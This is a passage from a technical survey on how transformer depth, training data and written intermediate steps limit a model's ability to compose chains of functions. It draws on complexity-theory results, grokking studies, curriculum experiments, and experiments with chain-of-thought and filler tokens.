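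Chen and colleagues also put the last function first, an order that would permit doubling. They block it by giving every function after the first an additional input, which appears only in the query at the end of the prompt. An entry in the second-to-last function's table can attend to the last function's table, but the additional input it needs for the lookup comes later in the text. The entry would have to prepare a result for every possible value of that input, and the proof makes the number of values too large for that. In an encoder, a transformer without causal masking, the table positions can attend to the query, so this obstacle disappears and the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of L.

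There is also evidence that no method needs far fewer layers than doubling. Sanford and colleagues show that a group of computers that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds can simulate a transformer, using a fixed number of rounds for each layer. According to a well-known conjecture about parallel computing, such computers need a number of rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N nodes from two separate rings of N/2 nodes. If the conjecture is true, k-hop induction heads need a number of layers proportional to log k. This result applies when k grows as a power of the prompt length, no faster than the square root of that length, and the width times the number of heads stays well below k.

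Depth has a similar effect in depth-first search, which explores a network of nodes by following one path as far as it goes. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that, for densely connected networks of N nodes, a single layer must have a size at least proportional to N², while little more than N is enough for two layers. Adding more layers exponentially increases how far ahead the model can look.

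### Chains of unlimited length

The proofs about Faye's message and its extension to more layers rely on large tables. A separate argument applies even to functions on five symbols, whose tables are tiny, and the difficulty there comes only from the length of the chain. It uses two classes of problems from complexity theory:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Its gates can count how many of their inputs are on, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length.
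- NC¹ contains the problems that a circuit of simple two-input gates can solve if its number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers believe that the reverse is false, but nobody has proved it.

The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its precision is limited to about log n bits per value for an input of n tokens. If the number of bits is also fixed, the transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits lack TC⁰'s counting gates.

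David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing bijections of five symbols is complete for NC¹, which means that every problem in NC¹ can be rewritten as a chain of such bijections. The identity represents "false", and a bijection that moves all five symbols around in one cycle represents "true". To compute "x and y", one applies the bijection p for x, then the bijection q for y, then undoes p, then undoes q. If either x or y is false, its bijection does nothing and the other bijection cancels with its reversal, leaving the identity. If both are true and the two cycles are suitably chosen, the result is another cycle of all five symbols, which represents "true" in the next step.

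Each "and" makes the chain four times as long, so a circuit with log₂ n layers becomes a chain of about 4^(log₂ n) = n² functions. This construction fails on four or fewer symbols because repeatedly combining functions this way eventually leaves only the identity.

If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could compose chains of every length on five symbols, it could solve every problem in NC¹, and TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. The five-symbol result of Liu and colleagues rests on the conjecture that the classes differ. Extra width does not help much. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers of fixed depth remain within TC⁰ even if their width grows polynomially with input length.

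The argument shows that a transformer of any fixed depth must fail at some chain length, but it doesn't determine that length for a particular model. The length could be 30 or 30 million.

### How far a given number of layers reaches

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers (the brackets mean rounding up) are enough for n tokens when each token changes a state that can take only a fixed number of values, as in chains of bijections on five symbols. This is doubling again, and it works here even though the prompt only names the functions. There are 60 even bijections of five symbols (those that an even number of swaps can produce), and composing any two of them gives another of the 60. One position can therefore hold the combined effect of a whole stretch of the chain, and the network needs to store only 60 × 60 = 3,600 products.

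The result extends to any associative operation, meaning one where the grouping of the items doesn't matter. If a few layers can combine two items, a number of layers proportional to log n can combine n items. Function composition is associative, so a network wide enough to merge two tables of 200 entries could also double the number of functions it has combined every few layers. For named functions on large sets, the obstacle is the width each merge requires.

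According to the formula, 29 layers are enough for 64 functions and 33 are enough for 128, so a 32-layer model has enough layers for at least 64. An 80-layer model has enough for at least 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 for these two depths because it leaves out the rounding. Deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a network of n nodes needs no more than 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes. But that construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is more than two million for 128 nodes.

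Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on 100 million chains of up to 1,024 functions, drawn from the 60 even bijections. The models had to give the combined result at every position. For each depth d, the researchers took the best model and recorded the greatest length n at which it was at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so doubling the length takes roughly five more layers. By this formula, 6 layers reach about 23 functions, 12 layers about 55 and 24 layers about 310.

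The proven formula guarantees only that 24 layers can compose 16 functions, fewer than they would compose at one lookup per layer. So the construction used in a proof may not be the most efficient, and training can find a better one.

Width had a much smaller effect. At six layers, doubling the width added about seven functions. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of around 2⁴⁹ to match the 310 functions that a 24-layer model reaches at a width of 512. As in the experiment with induction heads, the test chains were no longer than those in training.

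### What a ceiling predicts

For a twelve-layer model in the direct format, the different cases give very different ceilings:

| Functions and prompt | Method | Layers for k functions | Longest chain with 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tables in the weights, prompt gives only names | One lookup per layer | About k | About 12 |
| Each table once in the prompt, chain named afterwards | One lookup per layer | About k + 1 | About 11 |
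| A separate table in the prompt for each step, no causal masking | Doubling | log₂ k + 1 | 2,048 |
| 60 even bijections of five symbols, one token each | Learned in training | 4.8 log₂ k − 15.8 | About 55 |

The first three rows come from constructions and the last from a fit to trained models, so none is a proven maximum. Failure is certain only where a lower bound applies, and even then the bound guarantees only that the model gets at least one input wrong. The figures are still useful for judging a claim. If a twelve-layer model answers chains of 80 named functions on a large set in one pass, it is more likely to be using a shortcut than doing 80 lookups.

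A limit on steps per forward pass also cannot explain failures on chains well below that limit, such as the one Ramesh and colleagues saw with twelve layers and chains of five. Yao and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they changed only the amount of training data and kept the architecture the same. On unseen four-hop questions from their larger dataset, accuracy was 2% with the smallest training set and 100% with one a hundred times as large, so the network had enough layers in both cases.

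If a twelve-layer model trains on chains of up to four functions and fails on five, the architecture probably has enough layers for another hop, but the trained weights may not be able to perform it. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights. If the functions are memorized in those weights, the layer that performs the fifth hop needs its own copy of the function tables, and training on chains of up to four doesn't require that layer to have one.

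## What training on final answers alone teaches

In the direct format, training compares only the model's final answer with the correct one, so a model that memorizes every answer does as well on the training chains as one that composes the functions. The model may learn to compose them only late in training, or not at all.

### Memorizing first, composing later

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, followed an eight-layer transformer as it moved from memorizing to composing. They generated 2,000 entities with 20 random relations each, for a total of 40,000 single facts. The training data contained all of these facts, plus about 274,000 two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The other 5% appeared only as single facts.

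After 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but by then it had never answered more than 9.2% of the unseen two-hop questions built from the same facts correctly. Accuracy on the unseen questions kept rising with further training and approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call such late generalization grokking.

The team then compared the model's internal states at different stages of training. While the model was memorizing, its middle layers already contained the intermediate entity, but the final answer hardly depended on it. During grokking, the upper layers learned to use that entity to look up the second fact.

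The paper explains the change by how much each solution has to store. With nine two-hop questions per fact, memorizing requires storing 380,000 items, while composing requires at most two copies of the 38,000 facts, or 76,000 items. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the solution that stores less. The change came sooner with a stronger penalty or more questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

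Late generalization, or grokking, does not prove that a model has learned to compose, however. According to *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a model can grok without an internal path through the intermediate entity, and it can also acquire such a path without grokking. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) found in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* that very small transformers could get stuck memorizing two-hop answers one by one, even though composing would have given better results.

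### How many questions a model needs

The number of training questions rises steeply with chain length. Yao and colleagues trained twelve-layer transformers from scratch on questions with two, three or four hops. In the larger of their two datasets, 500 people form five tiers of 100, and each person has 20 relations, which lead to random people in the next tier. Every question starts in the bottom tier, so there are 40,000 possible questions with two hops, 800,000 with three and 16 million with four. The smaller dataset has 250 people and ten relations.

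Each model trained on all the single facts and a random sample of questions of one length. The researchers tried larger and larger samples and counted a task as learned when accuracy on unseen questions of that length passed 80%:

| Dataset | Hops | Smallest sample that worked | Share of possible questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with the next smaller sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 4,000 | 80% | 99.8% | not tested |
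| Smaller | 3 | 20,000 | 40% | 99.9% | 12.6% |
| Smaller | 4 | 80,000 | 16% | 96.4% | 9.2% |
| Larger | 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% | not tested |
| Larger | 3 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| Larger | 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 6.3% |

Each extra hop multiplied the required sample size by ten in the larger dataset and by four or five in the smaller one. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but they tested only three chain lengths and widely spaced sample sizes, so the rate is a rough estimate. Larger models, with up to 770 million parameters, needed the same sample sizes on the smaller dataset.

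The amount of training data needed depends on the number of possible relation sequences, not the number of lookups. With only one relation allowed at the first hop and one at the second, a model learned the four-hop task from 20,000 questions instead of two million, even though it still had to make four lookups. The number of questions needed grew quickly as more relations were allowed at those two hops.

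These models did much better than those of Pruthi and colleagues, but their test was easier. Pruthi and colleagues' models scored zero on unseen chains of bijections in the direct format. Yao and colleagues held out individual questions rather than whole relation sequences. With two million four-hop questions, each of the 160,000 possible sequences appeared in training with about 12 of the 100 starting people. Most test questions therefore combined a sequence seen in training with a starting person it had not been paired with, and none had more hops than the training questions.

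### Why partial progress is hard to detect

Wang, Nichani and colleagues, who proved the doubling result in the previous section, also show that if every training example has k steps, a broad class of learning methods needs resources that grow exponentially with k. Each step in their task applies a hidden bijection and then a random table from the prompt. The learner sees the tables, the starting symbol and the final answer, and must infer the k hidden bijections.

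The proof applies to learners that use statistical queries. Such a learner can only ask for averages over all possible examples, not inspect individual ones, and each average comes with a small error. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is similar because each update averages over many examples.

With N symbols, the learner needs either a number of queries that grows as N to a power proportional to k, or averages whose error shrinks at the same rate. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, so averages that accurate require exponentially many examples. About kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden bijections, but this kind of learner cannot extract that information efficiently.

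A small calculation shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose there are 26 letters and eight hidden bijections, and the learner's guess for each bijection is right on m letters. The random tables scramble the letters between one hidden bijection and the next, so each bijection multiplies the learner's advantage over guessing by (m − 1)/25. The expected accuracy is 1/26 + 25/26 × ((m − 1)/25)⁸:

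| Letters right in each hidden bijection | Accuracy on one step | Accuracy on eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| 13 | 50% | 4.1% |
| 24 | 92% | 53% |

A learner that has half of every bijection right does barely better than one that guesses. Going from one correct letter to two in all eight bijections doubles single-step accuracy but raises eight-step accuracy by less than one part in a hundred billion. That improvement is too small to detect with any realistic training set, so gradient descent gets almost no signal from it.

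### How shorter chains help

Including shorter chains in the training data removes the need for exponential resources. Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove this for a curriculum, which orders the training data from short chains to long ones. The chains have 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, and they can start at any point in the sequence of functions. In the first stage, the first layer learns the hidden bijections from single steps. In the second stage, the second layer learns to join two of these steps, and each later layer joins two stretches that the layer before it has learned.

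The number of examples needed is then proportional to k⁴N⁶, apart from logarithmic factors. For k = 8 and 26 letters, k⁴N⁶ is still more than a trillion, but doubling k multiplies it by only 16. If the number of examples grew exponentially with k, doubling k would square it.

The same guarantee holds if training mixes all the lengths from the start. A layer gets no useful training signal until the layer before it produces meaningful results, so the layers still learn in order. In an experiment, a more standard transformer learned the four-step task when it trained on a mixture of one-, two- and four-step chains, but failed when it trained only on four-step chains.

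The proof makes strong assumptions. The number of steps k must be a power of two, and the network has no feed-forward layers. The researchers also set part of each attention layer in advance to match the doubling construction, and they give each chain length its own output weights. In ordinary training, the network has to learn this structure without such help.

Yao and colleagues tested both approaches on their larger dataset. They added 32,000 two-hop questions to the three-hop training data, and 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions to the four-hop training data. The table gives the number of questions of the target length that a model then needed to pass 80%:

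| Training data | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|
| Target length only | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| All lengths mixed | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Short to long | 40,000 | 100,000 |

The curriculum cut the four-hop training set from two million questions to 232,000, including the shorter questions. The required number still grew with chain length. Mixing the lengths did not lower the requirement on this dataset, but on the smaller one it reduced the four-hop requirement from 80,000 questions to 40,000.

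Under the theorem, mixing and ordering work equally well. The results may differ in practice because the theoretical training procedure takes a single gradient step per layer, which leaves no opportunity to memorize. The models of Yao and colleagues went over the same questions many times, so they could memorize four-hop answers before they had learned the shorter lookups.

The internal states fit this account. In a model trained only on four-hop questions, the lookups for the first three intermediate people all appeared around step 17,000. With the curriculum, the first lookup appeared in the first stage and each later stage added another.

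None of this guarantees that the network can handle chains longer than those in training. The theorem covers chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k. The network in the proof has one layer for each of these lengths, so a chain of 2k steps would need another layer and another set of output weights, both untrained.

The curriculum experiment also shows that training on one length may help little at the next. After training on 32,000 two-hop questions and then 100,000 three-hop questions, models answered unseen three-hop questions perfectly. After a further 20,000 four-hop questions, their accuracy on unseen four-hop questions was only 9.4%. Training on three hops had made four-hop questions easier to learn, but the models still needed many four-hop examples.

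### Why the next hop is missing

A transformer needs separate copies of memorized functions because its layers run in a fixed order. Ramesh and colleagues argue this for two functions, f and g. To compute f and then g in one forward pass, the network needs g in a later layer than f, and the opposite order requires the reverse. A model that handles both orders therefore needs two copies of each function.

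In the simplest case, with K = 2, two layers that each hold both functions are enough. The chain f, g, f needs a third copy of f, but during training the third layer may have only passed on the finished answer.

The extra copy would need little space. The 2,000 facts of Kohli and colleagues amount to about 15,300 bits. Earlier work cited by Johnston and colleagues found that transformers can store about two bits per parameter, so one copy would fit in fewer than 8,000 parameters. The smallest model that Johnston and colleagues trained had 250,000 parameters, so lack of space is unlikely to be why the copy is missing.

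Ramesh and colleagues also use the argument to estimate how many different chains a model has to see. In the step-by-step format, the model can learn a function at one position and use it at all the others, but in the direct format it has to see each function at every position. The direct format therefore needs more training chains, by a factor proportional to the chain length.

This depends on module coverage, the extent to which each function appears in training at the positions, and next to the neighbours, that it will have in the test. In the design with five slots and five choices per slot, about 18 random chains are enough on average to show every choice in its slot. The direct model failed after 2,000 training chains, so seeing every function in every position is not enough, because the model can still memorize whole chains. Chains longer than K lack even this minimum coverage, since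 no function appeared at position K + 1 in training.

### Evidence for separate copies

The 5% of facts that Wang, Yue and colleagues kept out of the two-hop questions provide a test of this explanation. The model learned each of these facts but could not combine two of them, even after two million training steps. Its middle layers contained the correct intermediate entity, so the first lookup worked and only the second failed. The researchers conclude that the upper layers had never stored these facts, because no training question had used them as a second hop.

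Two further experiments support this conclusion. When the team made the last four layers share their weights with the first four, the model began to answer the questions it had failed, although it learned this more slowly than the other two-hop questions. Looped transformers take this weight sharing further. In the other experiment, the model had to compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages. This also takes two lookups, but neither depends on the other, so both can happen in the same layers. The model succeeded at this with facts it had seen only individually.

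Johnston and colleagues looked for the copies by measuring how much information a model has to store. They trained transformers of various sizes on facts about up to 250,000 fictional people with 17 relations to one another. Storing the facts would take 17 times as much space if the model memorized every two-hop answer as it would if it stored each fact once, and twice as much if it composed answers from two separate copies. The results best matched two copies when the models answered directly, but suggested only one when they wrote out the intermediate step.

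Johnston and colleagues also removed particular facts, people or relations from one position in the two-hop questions and tested the models on the missing combinations. In every case, the models' errors were consistent with storing facts separately for the first and second hop. The evidence is indirect, however. The estimate assumes a capacity of two bits per parameter, but their own models stored only about 1.6 on single facts, and classifiers trained on the models' internal states failed to find the intermediate answers.

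*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained first-hop facts into a model's earlier layers and second-hop facts into its later ones, so that the facts would be stored in the order the model needed them. The model still failed to answer two-hop questions about these facts in one pass, so missing copies of facts in later layers are not the only obstacle.

A later layer therefore needs both the right function table and the ability to accept the intermediate result in the form the earlier layer produces. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* describes the same problem, in which the deeper layers have not learned in training to use the intermediate entity as an input. Csordás and colleagues found a similar mismatch when their network used two internal codes for one symbol. So in an experiment on longer chains, copying the function tables into another layer may not be enough to add a hop.

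### Do the layers have to grow in step with the chain?

Yao and colleagues also varied the number of layers. They used the smaller dataset, with samples that were large enough for a twelve-layer model to learn each task:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

To get above 90%, the models needed three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. This looks like one layer per hop plus one more, but three data points are too few to rule out logarithmic growth, since 2 log₂ k + 0.8, rounded up, gives the same layer counts for k hops.

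Activation patching on a model trained on four-hop questions gives better evidence that the lookups happen one after another. Changing the first intermediate person had the greatest effect in the first layer. Changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third layers, and changing later people mattered in even deeper layers.

Their theorem is too weak to explain why four hops take five layers. For some sets of relations, it gives a lower bound of k/(8pdH) layers for k hops, where p is the number of bits per value, d the number of values per position and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the starting person does not affect where attention goes. With 16 bits, 768 values and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound exceeds one layer only for chains of more than about 1.2 million hops.

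Ramesh and colleagues conjecture that in their task, too, the number of layers has to grow linearly with the length of the chain, unless the network is extremely wide. The conjecture is probably too strong for functions on only ten symbols. Two ten-entry tables are easy to compose, so a network of moderate width could use the doubling method.

Limited width is one likely reason the models of Yao and colleagues did not use doubling. Merging whole tables of people takes far more width than combining the 60 bijections of Merrill and Sabharwal, whose models did show logarithmic growth.

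The training signal is another possible reason. Doubling requires the network to work out the second half of a chain before it has the result of the first half. Merrill and Sabharwal's models had to output the combined result at every position, so each training example also contained all the shorter chains from its starting point. Wang, Nichani and colleagues' curriculum also included chains that started in the middle. In Yao and colleagues' data, every question started in the bottom tier, so no multi-hop question covered only the later part of a longer one.

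The experiments in which the number of layers grew logarithmically and those with one lookup per layer differ in both width and training on shorter chains, so they do not show which matters more. A direct test would use large memorized tables and train on shorter chains from every starting point. If the number of layers still grew linearly, width would be the more likely cause.

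## Having the model write out each intermediate result

The step-by-step format spreads a chain over many forward passes, so each pass only has to apply one function. Given the prompt f g f g a, the first pass outputs c. The second pass then reads f g f g a c and applies g to c. A chain of any length k takes k passes with one lookup each.

Within a single pass, a value the model computes in its tenth layer can affect only later layers. Once the model writes that value as a token, the token becomes input to the next pass, where every layer can use it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

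Writing out intermediate results also removes several obstacles present in the direct format. The model needs only one copy of each function table, because every pass runs the same layers. An intermediate result c is written as the same token whether f or g produced it. The training signal covers every intermediate result, so it reflects even a small improvement on single hops.

### What a fixed number of layers can do with written steps

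A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compose arbitrarily long chains of bijections on five symbols in one pass, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Writing out intermediate results removes this limit. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth can carry out any circuit of T gates if it writes a number of tokens proportional to T. In their construction, the position encoding, which normally marks where a token stands in the text, also specifies the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs. In each pass, attention fetches the two inputs, the feed-forward part computes the gate, and the model writes the result. A chain of n bijections needs a circuit of size proportional to n, so it also needs a number of tokens proportional to n.

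The proof requires only constant precision and a width that grows with the logarithm of the input length. However, the wiring plan is part of the position encoding, so the proof allows a different network for each input length. It shows that some network can handle chains of 1,000 functions, but not that a network that handles 10 can also handle 11.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) constructs a single network that works for chains of every length. The network writes the current value after each pass and finds the next function by counting the values it has written so far. To do this, one attention head averages over a start marker, with value 1, and the written tokens, each with value 0. The average is 1 in the first pass, 1/2 in the second and 1/3 in the third. The network computes the same kind of fraction for each function name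 in the prompt from the name's position, and attention selects the name whose fraction matches. The feed-forward part then applies that function to the last written value.

This construction requires attention to give all its weight to the best match, or split it equally among tied matches. The number of bits per value has to grow with the logarithm of the text length, because 1/99 and 1/100 are harder to tell apart than 1/2 and 1/3. The network also needs a slightly more general form of layer normalisation, the operation that rescales the values between sublayers.

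The number of written tokens has to grow in step with the length of the chain. If a model writes only log₂ n tokens, each with two possible values, there are just n possible texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from those before it, so the whole computation still has a fixed depth. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a logarithmic number of written tokens leaves the transformer within AC⁰ or TC⁰, depending on its precision. Merrill and Sabharwal show that with polynomially many tokens, their version of the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

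These theorems concern the weights a network could have, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their constructions do not imply that a transformer can learn to use the steps. Li and colleagues did train models, on chains of permutations of five symbols among other tasks. One group of models learned to write out the intermediate results. Another group was trained to predict the same results at the prompt positions, but never received them as input. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers, while the models that wrote the steps solved the task. Both groups had the same labels, so the extra information in the labels cannot explain the difference. The researchers trained a separate model for each chain length, so the experiment doesn't test extrapolation.

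### A hundred chains are enough for three thousand

Ramesh and colleagues compared the two formats on new combinations of functions. In their main experiment, each of the five slots has its own four bijections plus the identity, for a total of 20 bijections and 3,125 possible chains. Each prompt contains one chain and a string of six symbols from a vocabulary of ten. The model writes the string that results from each of the five functions in the step-by-step format, and only the final string in the direct format.

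The transformers had twelve layers and trained on 100,000 examples, which came from a small or large selection of the possible chains. The researchers then tested each chain on 1,000 random strings. They ran further experiments in the direct format with only two functions per chain:

| Format | Functions in the chain | Chains in training | Accuracy on new chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | Five bijections or identities | 30–100 of 3,125 | Near-perfect |
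| Step-by-step | Five bijections or identities | Only single functions and the identity (21 chains) | Fails to generalise |
| Direct | Five bijections or identities | 2,000 of 3,125 | Fails to generalise |
| Direct | Two bijections | 500 of 625 | Fails to generalise |
| Direct | A bijection and a permutation | 250 of 625 | Generalises to all 625 |

About 18 random chains are enough to show every choice in its slot. The step-by-step models needed little more than that, while the direct models failed with a hundred times as many. Identity padding creates no equivalent chains in this design, and the training chains make up at most about 3% of the total, so neither equivalent chains nor broad training coverage can explain the step-by-step models' success.

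A model that has seen every function in training can still fail to compose them. In the 21 chains of the second row, at least four of the five slots hold the identity, so the model learns every function but never has to apply one to the output of another. It could fit these data equally well by finding the one function that isn't the identity and applying it to the original string, which may be why the models failed on chains of several functions. When the researchers added ten random chains to the 21, the model generalised to nearly all 3,125.

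The mix of training chains also determined which lengths were hard. Models trained on single functions did worst on chains of four or five, while models trained on 50 random chains did poorly on chains with few functions. Of the 3,125 chains, 74% contain four or five functions and fewer than 1% contain just one, so a random selection includes few short chains.

The step-by-step format also doesn't automatically let a model use a function in every slot. Ramesh and colleagues tested chains with functions in slots where they had not appeared in training. Five slots with 21 choices each allow more than four million arrangements. Models that had seen every function only in its usual slot failed on the other arrangements. Adding 100 rearranged chains to the training data helped, but accuracy still fell as more functions moved to unfamiliar slots.

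This may be because the functions' names reveal their usual slots. In models trained only on the usual order, the names of functions from the same slot had similar internal representations. Such a model can select the third function by looking for a name from the third group instead of counting to the third slot. Module coverage therefore still matters when the model writes out its steps, although this format needs far fewer chains to achieve it.

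The architecture also matters. The researchers trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on 50 chains in the same step-by-step format. The best one got almost every symbol right on the training chains but only 29% on new ones, where guessing gives 10%. An LSTM has to keep the list of functions in its running state, while a transformer can look back at the prompt in every pass.

### How one layer carries out a step

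A single layer is enough for the step-by-step format. Attention selects the function, and the feed-forward part applies it. Ramesh and colleagues construct weights that do this for a prompt with three functions and one symbol.

1. Every position in the text has a position vector, and the vectors come in matching pairs. The starting symbol has the same vector as the first function name, the first written result has the same vector as the second name, and the second result matches the third name.
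2. Attention at the newest symbol finds the function name with the matching vector and adds that name's code to the symbol's own code.
3. The feed-forward part has one hidden unit for every pair of a function and a symbol. Only the unit for the pair in question becomes active, and it produces the correct output symbol.

With 21 functions and ten symbols, this takes 210 hidden units. The trained models needed about 500 to do well, and the researchers suggest that the extra units make training easier.

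Making the network deeper did not help in this format. Accuracy on new chains fell when the network had very many layers, probably because such networks are harder to train. In the direct format, by contrast, even the easy combination of a bijection and a permutation required at least two or three layers.

The construction also shows why a model that succeeds on new combinations may still fail on longer chains. Its matching pairs of position vectors cover a fixed number of steps. The position vector of any additional function would have no match, so attention could not find that function, even though the feed-forward part could apply it. Merrill and Sabharwal's network avoids this problem by counting, but nothing in training on chains of fixed length favours counting over fixed pairs.

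### Five functions at most

The chains in these experiments had at most five functions, and some of the random training chains were already that long. The main result is therefore about new combinations of functions at lengths the model saw in training.

Another experiment by Ramesh and colleagues comes closer to testing length. They trained models on chains of exactly two, three, four or five functions and filled the remaining slots with identities. Models trained on chains of three generalised to most of the 3,125 chains. These must include many with four or five functions, because chains of up to three make up only 26% of the total. Identities do not count towards chain length, so K is 3 here and the model handles longer chains.

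However, every prompt still had five slots and the model always wrote five strings, so longer chains only required it to do real work in more of its passes. After training on chains of two, the model could usually carry out each step when given the correct preceding strings, but not when it had to continue from its own output.

In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) tested transformers on written chains longer than those in training. In their task, letters have numerical values, and a fixed rule connects each letter's value to the next. For example, B is always one more than A. They trained the three-layer transformers on fragments of two to six letters, mixed with unrelated letters that had random values, then tested them on complete chains of 5, 10 or 15 letters.

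When given the correct beginning of a chain, the models calculated the next letter's value almost perfectly, even in chains much longer than the fragments. But without an example in the prompt, they almost never produced the right letters in the right order. Including one worked example of a complete chain, with different numbers, greatly improved the results. Results also improved sharply once the fragments were about 30% as long as the complete chain.

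This task differs from function composition because the prompt doesn't list the steps, so the models have to work out which letter comes next. In function composition, a prompt such as f g f g a lists every function, and the corresponding difficulty is for the models to keep track of their place in the list.

### Writing only some of the results

A model can save tokens by writing only every m-th result. With m = 2, the answer to f g f g a is b d instead of c b a d. The first pass has to apply f and then g without writing the c in between, and the second pass does the same from b. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes how a procedure can compute two numbers of a sequence in each call, write only the second, and recompute the first whenever it needs it. We therefore can't tell from the written results how much work each pass does.

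If a model writes a result only after every m functions, each pass is as hard as a chain of length m in the direct format, and the training data needed rises steeply as m grows. But m stays fixed as the chain gets longer. If a model has mastered blocks of two, a chain of 100 functions takes 50 passes of the same difficulty. If it instead always writes exactly five results, each pass has to cover 20 of those functions, and more in longer chains.

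In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers on data that kept 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the written steps, chosen at random. One task was to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, with training lists of 4 and 16 numbers and test lists of 10. Another was to count the paths to a position, with training lengths of 20 and 40 and a test length of 30.

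| Task | Written steps in training | Accuracy at training lengths | Accuracy at the test length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest increasing subsequence | None | 97% | 14% |
| Longest increasing subsequence | All | 99.5% | 75% |
| Path counting | None | 83% | 21% |
| Path counting | All | 100% | 81% |

Keeping only 30–50% of the steps reduced accuracy at the test length, and models with more complete steps generalised better. Without any steps, accuracy at the test length stayed at about 30% even with ten million training examples.

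This is only indirect evidence about writing every m-th result. The random gaps made the number of steps in the next pass unpredictable, which makes the task harder than it would be with a regular pattern. Yet in preliminary experiments, leaving out a fixed portion of the steps had also considerably reduced accuracy on unfamiliar lengths. The test lengths also lay between the training lengths, so the results apply to lengths missing from within the training range, not to chains longer than K.

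Skipping steps can also help. *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (2024) includes an algebra problem in which the model's full answer contains an error because it divides most of the terms by C but leaves one undivided. The shorter answer moves two factors at once and is correct. Some of this merging appeared even though training began without any examples of skipped steps. Writing fewer intermediate results leaves fewer places for a wrong token but makes each pass harder, so the total error rate can rise or fall.

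### Filler tokens

Another way to give the model more passes is to have it output meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, before the answer. Each dot runs through all the layers, which adds computation but doesn't increase the number of dependent steps. A dot is the same token whatever the model has just computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. The internal state at a dot does contain results, but later positions can use a result from the tenth layer only in the eleventh layer or higher. A chain of dependent lookups therefore still has to fit into the available layers, however many dots the model outputs.

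In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that writing dots in place of intermediate results can help a transformer solve a problem that divides into independent parts. Given a list of short digit strings, the model has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. A four-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy with dots and failed without them, even with five times as many training steps. In the solution demonstrated in the training data, each dot can add one pair of inputs in one layer and look for a matching third in the next, without waiting for the results from other pairs.

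The models learned to use the dots only because some of their training examples showed the pairwise sums in place of them. They did not learn to use dots effectively from training examples in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as they do in a chain of functions.

Theoretical results also show that filler tokens such as dots cannot replace written results on chains of unlimited length, unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Pfau and colleagues explain that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can still solve only problems in TC⁰, and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that it can solve all of them. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that, at constant precision, greater depth still adds power when the number of filler tokens can be any polynomial.

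Dots could still let a given number of layers handle longer chains, because they provide the working space that the doubling method needs. They can replace the table entries in that method, with one dot for each possible input to each step, provided that the dots for the last function come first. A final layer brings the result to the position that outputs the answer, which makes log₂ k + 2 layers in total. For eight functions on 200 entities, this takes five layers and 1,600 dots, compared with eight written results. The experiments with dots described here do not test whether ordinary training would find such a solution.

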